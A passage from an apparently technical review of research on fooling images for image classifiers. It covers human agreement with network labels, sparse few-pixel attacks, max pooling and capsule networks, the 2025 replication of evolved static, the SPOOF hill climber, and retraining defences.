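| Real digits with altered pixels | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
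| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, people who agreed with AlexNet on two or more of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The same rule gives about 46% for the static experiment, because 26% of people clicking at random would match two or more of the eight images and 39% would match exactly one. The chance baseline for the 81% is therefore about 46%.

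The 29% average for static is 2.32 correct matches out of eight. Suppose a person can match k of the images and guesses the rest, never choosing the same image twice. Guessing adds one correct match on average, however many images remain, so the expected score is k + 1, and people could match about 1.3 of the eight images on average. If they guessed without ruling out images they had already used, the figure would be about 1.5.

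Ruling images out may also explain why accuracy improved during the test. Zhou and Firestone interpret the improvement as a practice effect, but their description of the procedure mentions no feedback that people could have learned from. The blog post suggests elimination instead, and its fitted line rises from about 23% on the first trial to 35% on the last. But elimination can't help on the first trial, and 23% is already nearly twice chance, so the effect is real but small.

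By the blog post's own measure, only 8.4% of people individually scored high enough to rule out chance. That makes the effect look even smaller, but 8.4% is also well above what guessing would produce. The post's code uses a 99% confidence interval for this experiment, so a person had to get at least five of the eight trials right, and fewer than one person in 200 would do that by guessing.

Firestone defended the original measure, the share of people whose agreement was above chance, in the review by comparing it to a trial of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong, even if nobody loses much. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the measure can show whether agreement exceeds chance, but they wanted to know how much agreement there was, and the average is clearly better for that. The original measure also depends on the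 length of the test, since with enough trials a tiny effect would put nearly everyone above chance.

The dispute was also about whether a few images produced most of the agreement. This was largely true of the 48 CPPN images. One of them, which AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 others was at or below chance. Agreement was more uniform across the eight static images, six of which were individually above chance by the blog post's strict standard.

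A different set of static images gave more uneven results. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, showed people ten noise-like images made for ImageNet classes, with ten labels to choose from. Agreement with the network's label ranged from 2.5% to 53% across the images, where guessing would give 10%. People therefore chose the network's label more often than chance for some images and less often for others. With so few images, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers use.

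### Static digits and static made with gradients

In the 2020 paper, Dujmović and colleagues also tested people on the static that had fooled LeNet. Their third experiment had 200 participants, two of whom they excluded for answering too fast. Each participant saw ten static and ten CPPN images made for ImageNet, and ten of each made for MNIST, and chose from ten labels for each image.

For static digits, average agreement was 10.43%, not significantly different from the 10% expected from guessing. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so if people can read these ten images at all, the effect is tiny. Agreement was slightly higher for CPPN digits, at 13.53%. For the images made for ImageNet, it averaged 26% over both encodings and was lower for static than for CPPN images.

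There are two plausible explanations for the difference between the two kinds of static, though nobody has tested them. The static for LeNet is grey, so it has no patches of colour that could suggest a robin or a jackfruit. It also evolved for only 200 generations instead of 20,000, so a visible pattern had much less time to build up.

For their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, both ImageNet networks, was over 99% confident in the chosen class. On each trial, each of 200 people saw three of these images and picked the one that best matched a label and five photographs. People agreed with each network at the chance level of one in three, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

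Firestone accepted this result but suggested that it might arise because the images contain features of the class that are too fine for people to see. Dujmović and colleagues reject the limits of eyesight as the main explanation for the disagreement between people and networks, because the same algorithm produces both images that people can match and images that they can't. As Firestone pointed out, though, their evidence comes from CPPN images, so it doesn't settle the question for static. People can see the individual pixels of static but could still miss a faint pattern spread over thousands of them.

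Zhou and Firestone had already limited their claim in a way that may exclude this kind of static. They conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the image still fools the network after changes such as rescaling, and it also fools other networks. The noise-like images that Hitaj and colleagues made did not meet the last two conditions.

### Naming an image without a list

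None of these experiments asked people to name static in their own words. Even the "What is this?" experiment supplied 48 labels, and it used CPPN images rather than static. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the classes without some idea of the options. They also doubt that their participants recognised most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to a familiar object.

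A forced choice hides this difference, because someone who sees only noise must still pick an answer. In the 2019 experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Their ratings were far below the networks' 99.6%, so many of their correct answers were probably tentative.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) includes a "cannot tell" option in a test designed for a related kind of image. Borji changed real pictures drastically while keeping the network's original label. At the largest changes, the pictures dissolve into coloured noise, yet the network remains almost 100% confident. A pilot supported the expected gap between people and the network, but its five participants were too few to give a reliable rate. The same test would suit evolved static well, particularly if people had to type a name for each image before seeing any labels.

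For now, the claim that people can't name static images unprompted is based on the judgement of researchers on both sides and on weak results when people chose labels from lists. The claim is very likely true of the static digits. If people can't pick the right digit from ten options, they are unlikely to think of it unaided.

### Whether people and networks use the same features

Zhou and Firestone say their results imply "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the features that people and networks prioritise. Their main evidence that the similarity goes beyond colour and rough shape is the experiment in which people chose between AlexNet's first and second choices of label, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. People preferred the first choice 61.6% of the time.

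Dujmović and colleagues thought AlexNet's second choice was a weak alternative, since the network had over 99% confidence in its first. For ten of the CPPN images, they offered people AlexNet's label alongside three others that they judged to share visible features with the image. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. The curve's colour is enough for people to rule out a bagel but not a table lamp, whereas AlexNet chose "volcano" from all 1,000 classes with near certainty.

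Firestone replied that human researchers had picked labels that looked right to them, so it was no surprise that other people found them tempting. This is a fair objection to treating 28.5% as the true level of agreement, but it does not explain why AlexNet was so certain. Nobody has repeated the experiment with static, where the clues are fainter and a competing label with similar colours would probably reduce agreement at least as much.

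Networks can also disagree with each other about a fooling image, so disagreement between people and one network is weak evidence of a fundamental difference. Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way with high confidence. When the alternative labels again suited the image, people agreed with the networks less often than they would have by guessing, and agreed more with one another.

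Brain scans support the same conclusion. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used gradients to make 40 noise-like images that AlexNet classified with over 99% confidence. They showed these images and matching photographs to three people, one of them an author. A model that predicted brain activity from ordinary photographs also worked for slightly altered photographs, but not for the noise. AlexNet gave the noise the same labels as the matching photographs, but its responses to the two were not similar in any layer before the output. The sample of people is small, but the finding about AlexNet does not depend on it.

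*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* studies images that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. When the researchers generated images to match a natural image's responses in a network's late stages, people typically could not recognise them. Other networks tended to fail on the same images as people did. Much of the mismatch therefore came from peculiarities of the individual network, which fits the finding that static evolved to fool one network transfers poorly to others.

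People are somewhat sensitive to the image changes that fool a network. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that slight changes designed to make a classifier label a photograph as a sheep, for example, also made people pick the altered photograph as the more sheep-like one more than half the time. But those photographs still clearly showed their original subjects, and the effect was much weaker on people than on machines.

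Networks trained to resist small changes to an image also differ from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. On average, 17 additional models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were not noise-like, so these figures do not measure how recognisable static is.

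Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, but a classifier has no way to express the difference. On this account, a person who matches a reddish smudge to "robin" has noticed a resemblance. This explanation fits the evidence on static better than the claim of shared features does. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also questions whether people would use such features to categorise things even if they could recognise them.

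## Fooling images made from a few pixels, 2020 to 2022

People can match some of the 2014 static images to their labels, so those images contain faint cues that a network might also respond to. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) pointed to an evolved "armadillo" with a patch that resembles the animal's shell. They asked whether an image with no class-like pattern of any size could still fool a network.

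Their test case is the sparse fooling image, a single flat colour with a few altered pixels. Formally, it is an image

z = b·1 + α

where b is the background value, 1 is an image with the value 1 at every pixel, and α is zero everywhere except at no more than k pixels. With k = 5, the search can alter about 0.5% of a 32 by 32 picture. Kumano and colleagues did not show the images to test participants, but five isolated dots can hardly depict a horse.

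### A theorem for bounded pixels

Hein and colleagues' theorem about high confidence far from the data assumes that pixel values can grow without limit. Kumano and colleagues looked for a condition that applies when every pixel must stay between a minimum r and a maximum R. Their simplest case is a linear model with two classes. If δ_i is pixel i's weight for class 1 minus its weight for class 2, the margin in favour of class 1 is the sum of each pixel's value times its δ_i. The model gives class 1 a confidence of at least M if this margin is at least ln(M/(1 − M)), which is about 4.6 for 99% confidence.

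If the δ_i add up to more than zero, the theorem uses a background of R and lowers the k pixels with the most negative δ_i to r. A sparse fooling image with confidence M exists if

ln(M/(1 − M)) ≤ R Σδ_i + (R − r) N

where N is the combined size of those k negative values, counted as a positive number. Otherwise the background is r, the k pixels with the largest positive δ_i rise to R, and the condition is

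ln(M/(1 − M)) ≤ r Σδ_i + (R − r) P

where P is the sum of those k positive values. In both formulas, the first term is the margin of the flat background and the second is what the altered pixels add.

Suppose an image has six pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and δ = (3, 2, 1, −2, −2, −3). The entries of δ sum to −1, so the background is black, with a margin of 0 and 50% confidence. Turning the first pixel white raises the margin to 3 and the confidence to 95.3%. Turning the second white as well raises them to 5 and 99.3%.

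The theorem's condition is sufficient but, contrary to its statement, not necessary, because the sign of the sum does not always identify the better background. With δ = (10, −4, −4) and k = 1, the sum is 2, so the theorem uses a white background with one black pixel, which gives a margin of 6. A black background with the first pixel white gives a margin of 10. Using the larger of the two right-hand sides corrects the error and shows that sparse fooling images exist in slightly more cases than the theorem covers.

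Whether a few pixels are enough depends on how the weights are distributed. If every δ_i were +0.05 or −0.05, in equal numbers, five white pixels on black would give a margin of only 0.25, or 56% confidence, and reaching 99% would take 92 pixels. The theorem shows that keeping pixels within their normal range is no protection if some of them have large weights, but it doesn't show that five pixels can fool any particular network.

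Kumano and colleagues also derive sufficient conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for a kernel method of degree two. The achievable margin grows in proportion to k in the linear model, to k times the number of hidden units in the network, and to k² in the kernel method, where every pair of altered pixels contributes. They conclude that complex models are more likely to be vulnerable. This inference is weak because the last two growth rates assume that all the relevant weights are positive, and a wider network usually has smaller weights. Some earlier experiments also suggest the opposite, since Krotov and Hopfield's networks became harder to fool as the power in their response function rose.

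### The search by differential evolution

To find sparse fooling images for real networks, Kumano and colleagues used differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that builds its mutations from the differences between members of the population. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, had used it to find single pixels that change the label of a real photograph. The adapted version works as follows:

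1. Create 500 random candidates. Each one lists k pixels, with five numbers per pixel: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. Every position is equally likely. The colour values come from a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, and any value outside the range moves to the nearest limit.
2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random, a, b and c, and compute a new candidate, a + 0.5 × (b − c).
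3. Paint the new candidate's pixels onto the background and run the classifier. If its confidence in the target class is higher than the old candidate's, the new candidate takes the old one's place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 3,000 rounds and keep the best image.

Suppose k = 1 and the image is grey, so each pixel needs only two coordinates and a brightness. If a is (10, 20, 0.6), b is (14, 8, 0.9) and c is (6, 12, 0.5), the new pixel is at (14, 18) with a brightness of 0.8.

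Candidates start far apart, so early steps are large. As the population gathers around good solutions, the steps shrink without a preset schedule like the one that stalled the 2014 ImageNet runs. The search also used up to 1.5 million queries per image, compared with 8,000 per class in 2014.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The targets were three convolutional networks, VGG16, Network in Network (NiN) and ResNet50, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They were only 80% to 84% accurate, while Su and colleagues' networks reached 85% to 88% on a noisier set of test pictures, so better-trained networks might behave somewhat differently.

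Kumano and colleagues made 50 images for each combination of network, background colour, target class and k. With five pixels on black, VGG16's average confidence was 99% for all ten classes. Even one pixel was enough for an average of at least 94% in five of them. Other networks and backgrounds were harder. The table counts the classes, out of ten, for which five-pixel images averaged at least 90% confidence:

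| Background | VGG16 | NiN | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Grey | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| White | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Red | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Not all of these successes are due to the altered pixels. VGG16 already classified a plain blue image as a plane with 95% confidence and a plain red one with 97%, and ResNet50 classified a plain green one as a plane with 99%. The results on black are more impressive, because changing five pixels raised VGG16's confidence in "plane" from 0% to 99%.

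That jump is hard to explain as the sum of many tiny effects, which is how the linear argument explains static. Raising the confidence p from below 1% to 99% increases ln(p/(1 − p)) by at least 9.2, so each pixel contributed at least 1.8 on average, over 30 times the estimate of 0.05 per altered pixel for LeNet. Differential evolution had selected the most effective pixels, and each has three colour values, but the gap is still large. After changing single pixels in photographs, Su and colleagues similarly concluded that small effects across many pixels might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive.

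On blue, VGG16's average confidence was 0% for five of the ten classes with five altered pixels, and for "car" it stayed at 0% even with 125. Kumano and colleagues attribute these failures to the search, and their results support this explanation. An image with five altered pixels also satisfies the definition for k = 25, so a perfect search could never do worse with a larger k. Yet VGG16's average confidence for "bird" on green fell from 74% at k = 5 to 31% at k = 25. This is probably partly because the pixels in a candidate's list are in arbitrary order, so the formula in step 2 often combines unrelated pixels, and more pixels make this worse.

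A second method confirmed that blue "cars" exist. It starts from a photograph and uses gradients to find a sparse image that produces similar activity in a late layer of the network. In simplified form, it minimises

‖Φ(z) − Φ(x)‖² / ‖Φ(x)‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where Φ is the layer's output, x is the photograph, and the second term penalises the total amount of change to the background. This produced blue-background images that VGG16 classified as cars. The method does not fix the number of altered pixels, however, and Kumano and colleagues leave open whether five would do.

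### What the network might be responding to

Kumano and colleagues compared how VGG16's second-to-last layer responded to real photographs and to sparse fooling images on black backgrounds. When they projected the responses onto two dimensions, the fooling images for each class landed close to the photographs of that class. They inferred that pictures with nothing visibly in common become extremely similar inside the network.

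The two-dimensional projection may hide differences in other dimensions, though, and Zhang and colleagues found no such similarity between noise and photographs in AlexNet's layers before the output. Both findings can be true, since the networks, images and measures all differ. But the projection alone is weak evidence that a detector could not separate sparse fooling images from photographs.

The altered pixels may also be meaningful to the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked as much of each CIFAR-10 photograph as they could while keeping a network's confidence at 99%. Three types of network, including VGG16, needed on average fewer than 5% of the original pixels. New networks trained only on photographs reduced to 5% of their pixels in this way lost little accuracy on similarly reduced test photographs.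 Scattered pixels that look like nonsense to people can therefore carry real statistical information about the class. However, the researchers used a trained network to choose which pixels to keep, and the positions of those pixels may be part of the signal.

Images of five dots on black are even sparser and don't come from photographs, so Carter and colleagues' result does not fully explain them. But it does weaken the inference that an image has no features because people see none. Kumano and colleagues suggest something similar, because some of their images worked on more than one network. Of the five-pixel images that ResNet50 classified with at least 90% confidence, 45% also reached 90% on VGG16. In the other direction, only 9% did. Some of this agreement probably comes from the backgrounds, since both networks tended to label plain blue as a plane.

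### Larger photographs

Five pixels are about 0.01% of a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture. Kumano and colleagues searched for one five-pixel fooling image per class on a version of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with 500 rounds instead of 3,000, and almost every search failed. The dog and cat classes were especially difficult, as they had been for CPPN images in 2014. Kumano and colleagues likewise suspect that competition between similar classes is the reason.

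A much longer search, using ten pixels on grey, 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds (about 30 million queries), produced an image that ResNet50 classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. This one success doesn't show that the method would work for the other 999 classes, and centipede may be an easy one, since it was also among the classes for which static fooled AlexNet in 2014. Still, it shows that the failures were partly due to the limits on pixels and queries. Gupta and colleagues later succeeded on ImageNet with a hill climber that altered about 1 to 4% of the pixels.

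### Is max pooling to blame?

Kumano and colleagues trace the weakness to max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that divides a layer's output into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. This preserves the fact that a feature occurred somewhere in the block, but not its exact position. On this account, scattered dots can trigger features in an arrangement that never occurs in a real picture, and pooling discards the position information that would show the arrangement is wrong.

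To test this, they trained four networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One network was fully connected, with no convolutional layers. Two were convolutional and differed only in whether they had max pooling layers. The fourth was a capsule network. For each class and background, the researchers made ten five-pixel images and reported the best. The table gives the number of classes, out of ten, in which the best image reached 90% confidence:

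| Network | MNIST, black | MNIST, grey | MNIST, white | Fashion, black | Fashion, grey | Fashion, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Convolutional, max pooling | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Capsule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network with max pooling was clearly the easiest to fool overall, so max pooling may make fooling easier, but sparse fooling images do not depend on it. On a black background, the version without pooling was just as vulnerable on MNIST, reaching 100% for every digit. On a grey background, the search also succeeded against the fully connected network, which has no pooling, for all ten classes of both datasets.

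It is doubtful that the network without pooling resisted fooling even on grey backgrounds. On MNIST, its confidence reached 100% for the digit 2 and no more than 1% for any other digit. The likeliest explanation is that it classified plain grey as a 2 with near certainty and that adding five dots did not change the result. If so, the blank background had already fooled it. Kumano and colleagues do not report these networks' confidence on the plain backgrounds, so this is a guess.

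Removing the pooling layers also changes more than how the network handles position. The feature maps no longer shrink between layers, so the first fully connected layer has many more weights, and each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a smaller part of the image. Either change could affect the result.

Su and colleagues' experiment offers an indirect check with real photographs, because one of their three networks had no max pooling. On the standard CIFAR-10 test pictures, changing one pixel changed that network's label for 22.6% of the images, compared with 35.2% for NiN and 31.4% for VGG16, which both use max pooling. On the noisier set, the figures were 68.7% for the network without max pooling, 72.9% for NiN and 63.5% for VGG16, so VGG16 was the hardest to fool. These results are at most weak support for the hypothesis, and the vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues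 found easiest to fool has no max pooling.

### The capsule network's low figures

A 90% confidence threshold is meaningless for the capsule network, because its average confidence in real digits was only 20%, even though it classified 99% of them correctly. Its highest confidence in any sparse fooling image was 22%, which is why it looks immune in the table.

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, introduced the design. A capsule is a group of units whose combined output is a vector. The vector's length indicates whether something is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Capsules in one layer send their output mainly to those capsules in the next layer whose output agrees with their predictions, which preserves information about position that max pooling throws away. If s is a capsule's total input, the length of its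 output is

‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)

which is always below 1. An input of length 3 gives an output of length 0.9. Training penalises the correct class only if its length is below 0.9, and the other classes only if theirs are above 0.1.

Kumano and colleagues do not explain the figure of 20%, but applying a softmax to these lengths would produce it. With a length of 0.9 for the correct digit and 0.1 for the other nine, the confidence is

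e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 9e^0.1) ≈ 19.8%

The highest possible value is about 23.2%, when the target class has a length of 1 and the others have 0. Equal lengths give 10%. Even 18% is substantial on this scale, since the target class needs a length of about 0.7 to reach it if the others are at 0.

A fairer test is whether the network is as confident in a sparse fooling image as it is in real pictures. The search passed this test for two of the ten digits and seven of the ten types of clothing, counting the best result on any of the three backgrounds. The capsule network could be fooled on MNIST, but it was still harder to fool than the network with max pooling.

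Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that preserving position makes a network robust. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, cite earlier work in which adversarial attacks fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. In their own tests on shifted, rotated and stretched digits, the capsule network was 79% accurate. A simple convolutional network reached 94.1%, although it averages each feature over the whole image, which discards even more information about position. These results do not directly refute the max-pooling hypothesis, because distorted digits are a very different challenge from dots on a flat background.

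### Retraining with an outlier class

Kumano and colleagues also tried the defence that Nguyen and colleagues had tested with CPPN images. They generated 6,000 sparse fooling images against VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each with 1 to 100 altered pixels on a black background. They added 5,000 of them to the training data as an eleventh, "outlier" class and kept 1,000 for testing. After retraining, they searched for fooling images against the new network and repeated the cycle.

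| Retraining rounds | Sparse images in training | Accuracy on photographs | Held-out sparse images detected | Success of a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | – | 99% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 77% | 100% | 62% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 78% | 100% | 35% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 79% | 100% | 19% |

Every retrained network detected all the held-out images, which came from the same searches as its training examples, but this did not mean it could resist the next search, which succeeded 89% of the time after the second round. As with LeNet in 2014, the protection did not improve steadily. It also varied by class. After four rounds, the search still succeeded for 75% of images aimed at "car" but for none aimed at "dog" or "frog".

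By then the outlier class had four times as many training images as any ordinary class, which should itself have made fooling the network harder. But when the researchers switched the background from black to white, the success rate against the final network returned to 99%. The network had apparently learned to recognise dots on black. Training on several backgrounds might have fixed this, but Kumano and colleagues do not report trying it. They note that simple filtering could remove the dots, which would work on any background, but they doubt that filters could cover every kind of image so far from natural ones.

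## The 2025 replication on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

The 2014 finding that static rarely fools an ImageNet network came from testing one network with one search budget. In December 2025, Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the evolutionary search on three networks, first with roughly the original number of queries and then with about six times as many. With more queries, the search produced static that AlexNet classified with over 99% confidence for at least half of its classes.

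The other two networks were newer than AlexNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers, in which shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers, and then repeatedly mixes information between the squares. In this mixing step, called attention, the contents of the squares determine how much each one contributes to the others. Standard versions of AlexNet classify about 57% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with about 81% for ViT-B/16.

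Nguyen and colleagues had expected that improvements on AlexNet would probably not change their results. For noise-like images evolved with the original budget, this held for ResNet-50 but not for the transformer, which was much easier to fool.

### Static with six times the budget

At about 8,000 queries per class, the median confidence on AlexNet was 25.89%, close to the 21.59% from 2014. The table compares this with the result at 50,000 queries per class. The margins are calculated from the confidences, assuming that the other 999 classes all have equal scores.

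| Network | Median, 8,000 queries | Margin | Median, 50,000 queries | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 5.9 | 99.91% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 6.0 | 79.51% | 8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 9.9 | 99.49% | 12.2 |

The margin helps explain why confidence on AlexNet jumped from 26% to almost 100%. Six times as many queries multiplied the margin by about 2.4, and the shorter search had stopped at a point where a few more units of margin would greatly increase the softmax confidence.

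Nguyen and colleagues described high-confidence static for ImageNet as possible "though rare", based on 45 classes that reached 99% or more. AlexNet's median of 99.91% in the replication means that at least 500 classes reached 99%. High-confidence static was therefore rare mostly because the original search was limited, and AlexNet has no general resistance to it. The 2014 conclusion holds up better for ResNet-50, since half of its classes were at or below 79.51% after 50,000 queries. For ViT-B/16, it would have been wrong even with the 2014 query budget.

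The larger budget was hard to run in 2014, when 20,000 generations would have taken around 16 days on 128 processor cores. The same three researchers and two others later ran 50 million queries, or 50,000 for each of 1,000 targets, against a vision transformer of similar size in 2.36 hours on one graphics processor. That search was simpler than the evolutionary one, but most of the difference in running time comes from the hardware.

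### Static and CPPN images at equal budgets

Gupta, Adami and Dolson also repeated the CPPN search. Its original budget was about 2,000 queries per class, a quarter of the budget for static. The extended budget was the same for both encodings. The next table gives the mean confidence over all 1,000 target classes.

| Network and images | Mean, original budget | Mean, 50,000 queries | Classes above 50% at 50,000 queries |
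|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, static | 37.83% | 93.76% | at least 87% |
| AlexNet, CPPN | 76.74% | 91.43% | at least 82% |
| ResNet-50, static | 35.02% | 71.52% | at least 50% |
| ResNet-50, CPPN | 50.44% | 72.77% | at least 45% |
| ViT-B/16, static | 93.49% | 99.13% | at least 98% |
| ViT-B/16, CPPN | 69.10% | 87.23% | at least 74% |

A confidence above 50% guarantees that the network ranks the target class first. The last column gives lower limits, and the true shares are probably higher. If a share q of the classes were at 50% or below, the mean could not exceed 1 − q/2, so with a mean of 93.76%, at most 12.5% of classes can be at or below 50%. For static on ResNet-50, the median sets a tighter limit than the mean.

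The clearest ImageNet result of 2014 was that CPPN images fooled AlexNet far more effectively than static. In the 2025 replication, with equal budgets, static did slightly better than CPPN images on AlexNet, about equally well on ResNet-50 and clearly better on ViT-B/16. A CPPN search improves quickly at first because one mutation can redraw the whole picture, but its final results on these networks were no better.

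Competition between similar classes probably held back the 2014 search. The averages in the replication imply that at most 124 of AlexNet's classes finished at or below 50%. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and cats, so at least six of those passed 50%. The harder half of all the classes averaged about 87.5%. Competition between similar breeds evidently slows the search for static, but with enough queries evolution can usually find an image that separates them.

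### Differences from the 2014 experiment

Several details of the setup could have affected the comparison. The newer images are 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, about a quarter fewer than the 196,608 in the original genome. The replication also doesn't mention averaging over ten crops.

How colour is encoded could matter too. Nguyen and colleagues stored each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Changing the hue of a nearly black pixel has almost no effect on the network's input, so the search wastes some of its mutations. Mutating red, green and blue directly avoids this because those values are the network's input.

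Smaller images, a single view and a more direct colour code should all help the search, but at 8,000 queries the median on AlexNet was only about four percentage points higher than in 2014. Unless two larger effects happened to cancel, none of these differences explains the rise to 99.91%.

The mutation schedule is harder to dismiss because it matters mostly in long runs. Under the 2014 rule, nearly all the children were exact copies of their parents by generation 20,000. If the extended runs kept that rule, the extra generations contributed almost nothing, and the gain came from the larger population, which tested more children while mutations were still frequent. If the mutation rate fell more slowly, the extra generations could have contributed too. Gupta, Adami and Dolson increased the population and the number of generations together, so their experiment does not separate the two effects.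 It shows that a larger search succeeds on AlexNet, but not whether the 2014 program would have succeeded with more generations alone, though its mutation schedule suggests it would not have.

### Changing one colour value at a time

Gupta, Adami and Dolson then introduced a simpler method, SPOOF, which has no population, archive or mutation schedule. It is a hill climber that works on one image for one class:

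1. Start with a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels and record the network's confidence in the target class.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels (red, green or blue).
3. Give that channel a random new value.
4. Run the network on the changed image. If the confidence in the target class has risen, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until the search has used 50,000 queries.

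Suppose the target is "bubble" and the network gives the black canvas a confidence of 0.10%. The search sets the green channel of one pixel to 200, the confidence rises to 0.11%, and the search keeps the change. It then changes the red channel of another pixel, which lowers the confidence to 0.108%, so it turns that pixel back to black.

The black canvas in step 1 removes the starting noise that makes up most of an evolved static image. Every dot in the finished picture raised the confidence when the search added it. The direct encoding can keep harmful changes along with helpful ones, but step 4 prevents this by testing each change separately. Testing one change at a time makes SPOOF's steps small, since each query can improve only one of the image's 150,528 numbers. Even without repeats, 50,000 queries would reach only a third of them.

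The results are scattered coloured dots on black, closer to Kumano and colleagues' sparse fooling images than to static. A person would recognise nothing in them, but the networks' median confidence was high:

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.23% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.63% |

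The median share of pixels changed was much the same, ranging from 1.25% to 3.62%. The ResNet-50 images had an average of about 620 of their 50,176 pixels changed, and the ViT-B/16 images had about 1,820.

SPOOF makes sparse images with little computation, and Gupta, Adami and Dolson describe it as reaching confidence comparable to or higher than that of the evolutionary methods. This is fair for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but not for AlexNet. There, SPOOF's mean confidence was 18 percentage points below that of evolved static with the same budget, and the less successful half of the classes averaged 51 to 54%.

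On MNIST, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet after 500 queries per digit, changing 21.08% of the pixels. It therefore kept about one change in three. LeNet behaved somewhat like the earlier linear example of static, in which half of all random changes raise the margin. On the ImageNet networks, however, SPOOF kept only roughly one change in 80 for ResNet-50 and one in 27 for ViT-B/16, so the great majority of single dots lowered the confidence or left it unchanged. A linear model poorly describes how these networks respond to isolated dots, even though hill climbing still works on them.

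Progress also slowed. ViT-B/16 reached a median of 95%, a margin of about 9.8, after 13,700 queries. The remaining 36,300 queries added only about 2.6 to the margin, which therefore grew ten times more slowly per query than in the first 13,700.

### Starting from a random canvas

Starting from a white canvas slowed SPOOF slightly, and a canvas of random pixels gave the worst results of the three. The random-pixel test is the closest to evolving static, since the image starts as noise and stays noisy.

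Part of the delay arises because random changes to static are smaller than random changes to a black image. A random new value differs from black by half the brightness range on average, but from another random value by only a third. In a linear model, where each pixel's effect is independent of the others, this would make the climb about a third slower. In a real network, a pixel's effect also depends on the other pixels. A single red dot on black contrasts strongly with its surroundings, while the same dot in static replaces one irregularity with another.

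In its account of this test, the paper describes ResNet-50 as strongly resistant when the search starts from a black canvas, but its main results from a black canvas include a median of 98.02% for that network. The description probably refers to the random canvas, because the next sentence compares the pattern with that of the direct encoding and mentions noise across all of pixel space. If so, ResNet-50 resisted both methods that work with dense noise, and ViT-B/16 resisted neither.

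### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta, Adami and Dolson tested, as Nguyen and colleagues had, whether an extra class for fooling images would protect the networks. For each network, they collected 12,000 fooling images and added them as class 1,001, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. They retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Accuracy on the validation set recovered within ten passes through the data. They then ran the searches again on the retrained networks.

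| Network and attack | Mean before retraining | Mean after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CPPN (original budget) | 76.74% | 71.39% |
| AlexNet, static (50,000 queries) | 93.76% | 92.43% |
| AlexNet, SPOOF | 75.42% | 78.42% |
| ResNet-50, CPPN (original budget) | 50.44% | 55.04% |
| ResNet-50, static (50,000 queries) | 71.52% | 16.06% |
| ResNet-50, SPOOF | 79.53% | 82.47% |
| ViT-B/16, CPPN (original budget) | 69.10% | 65.67% |
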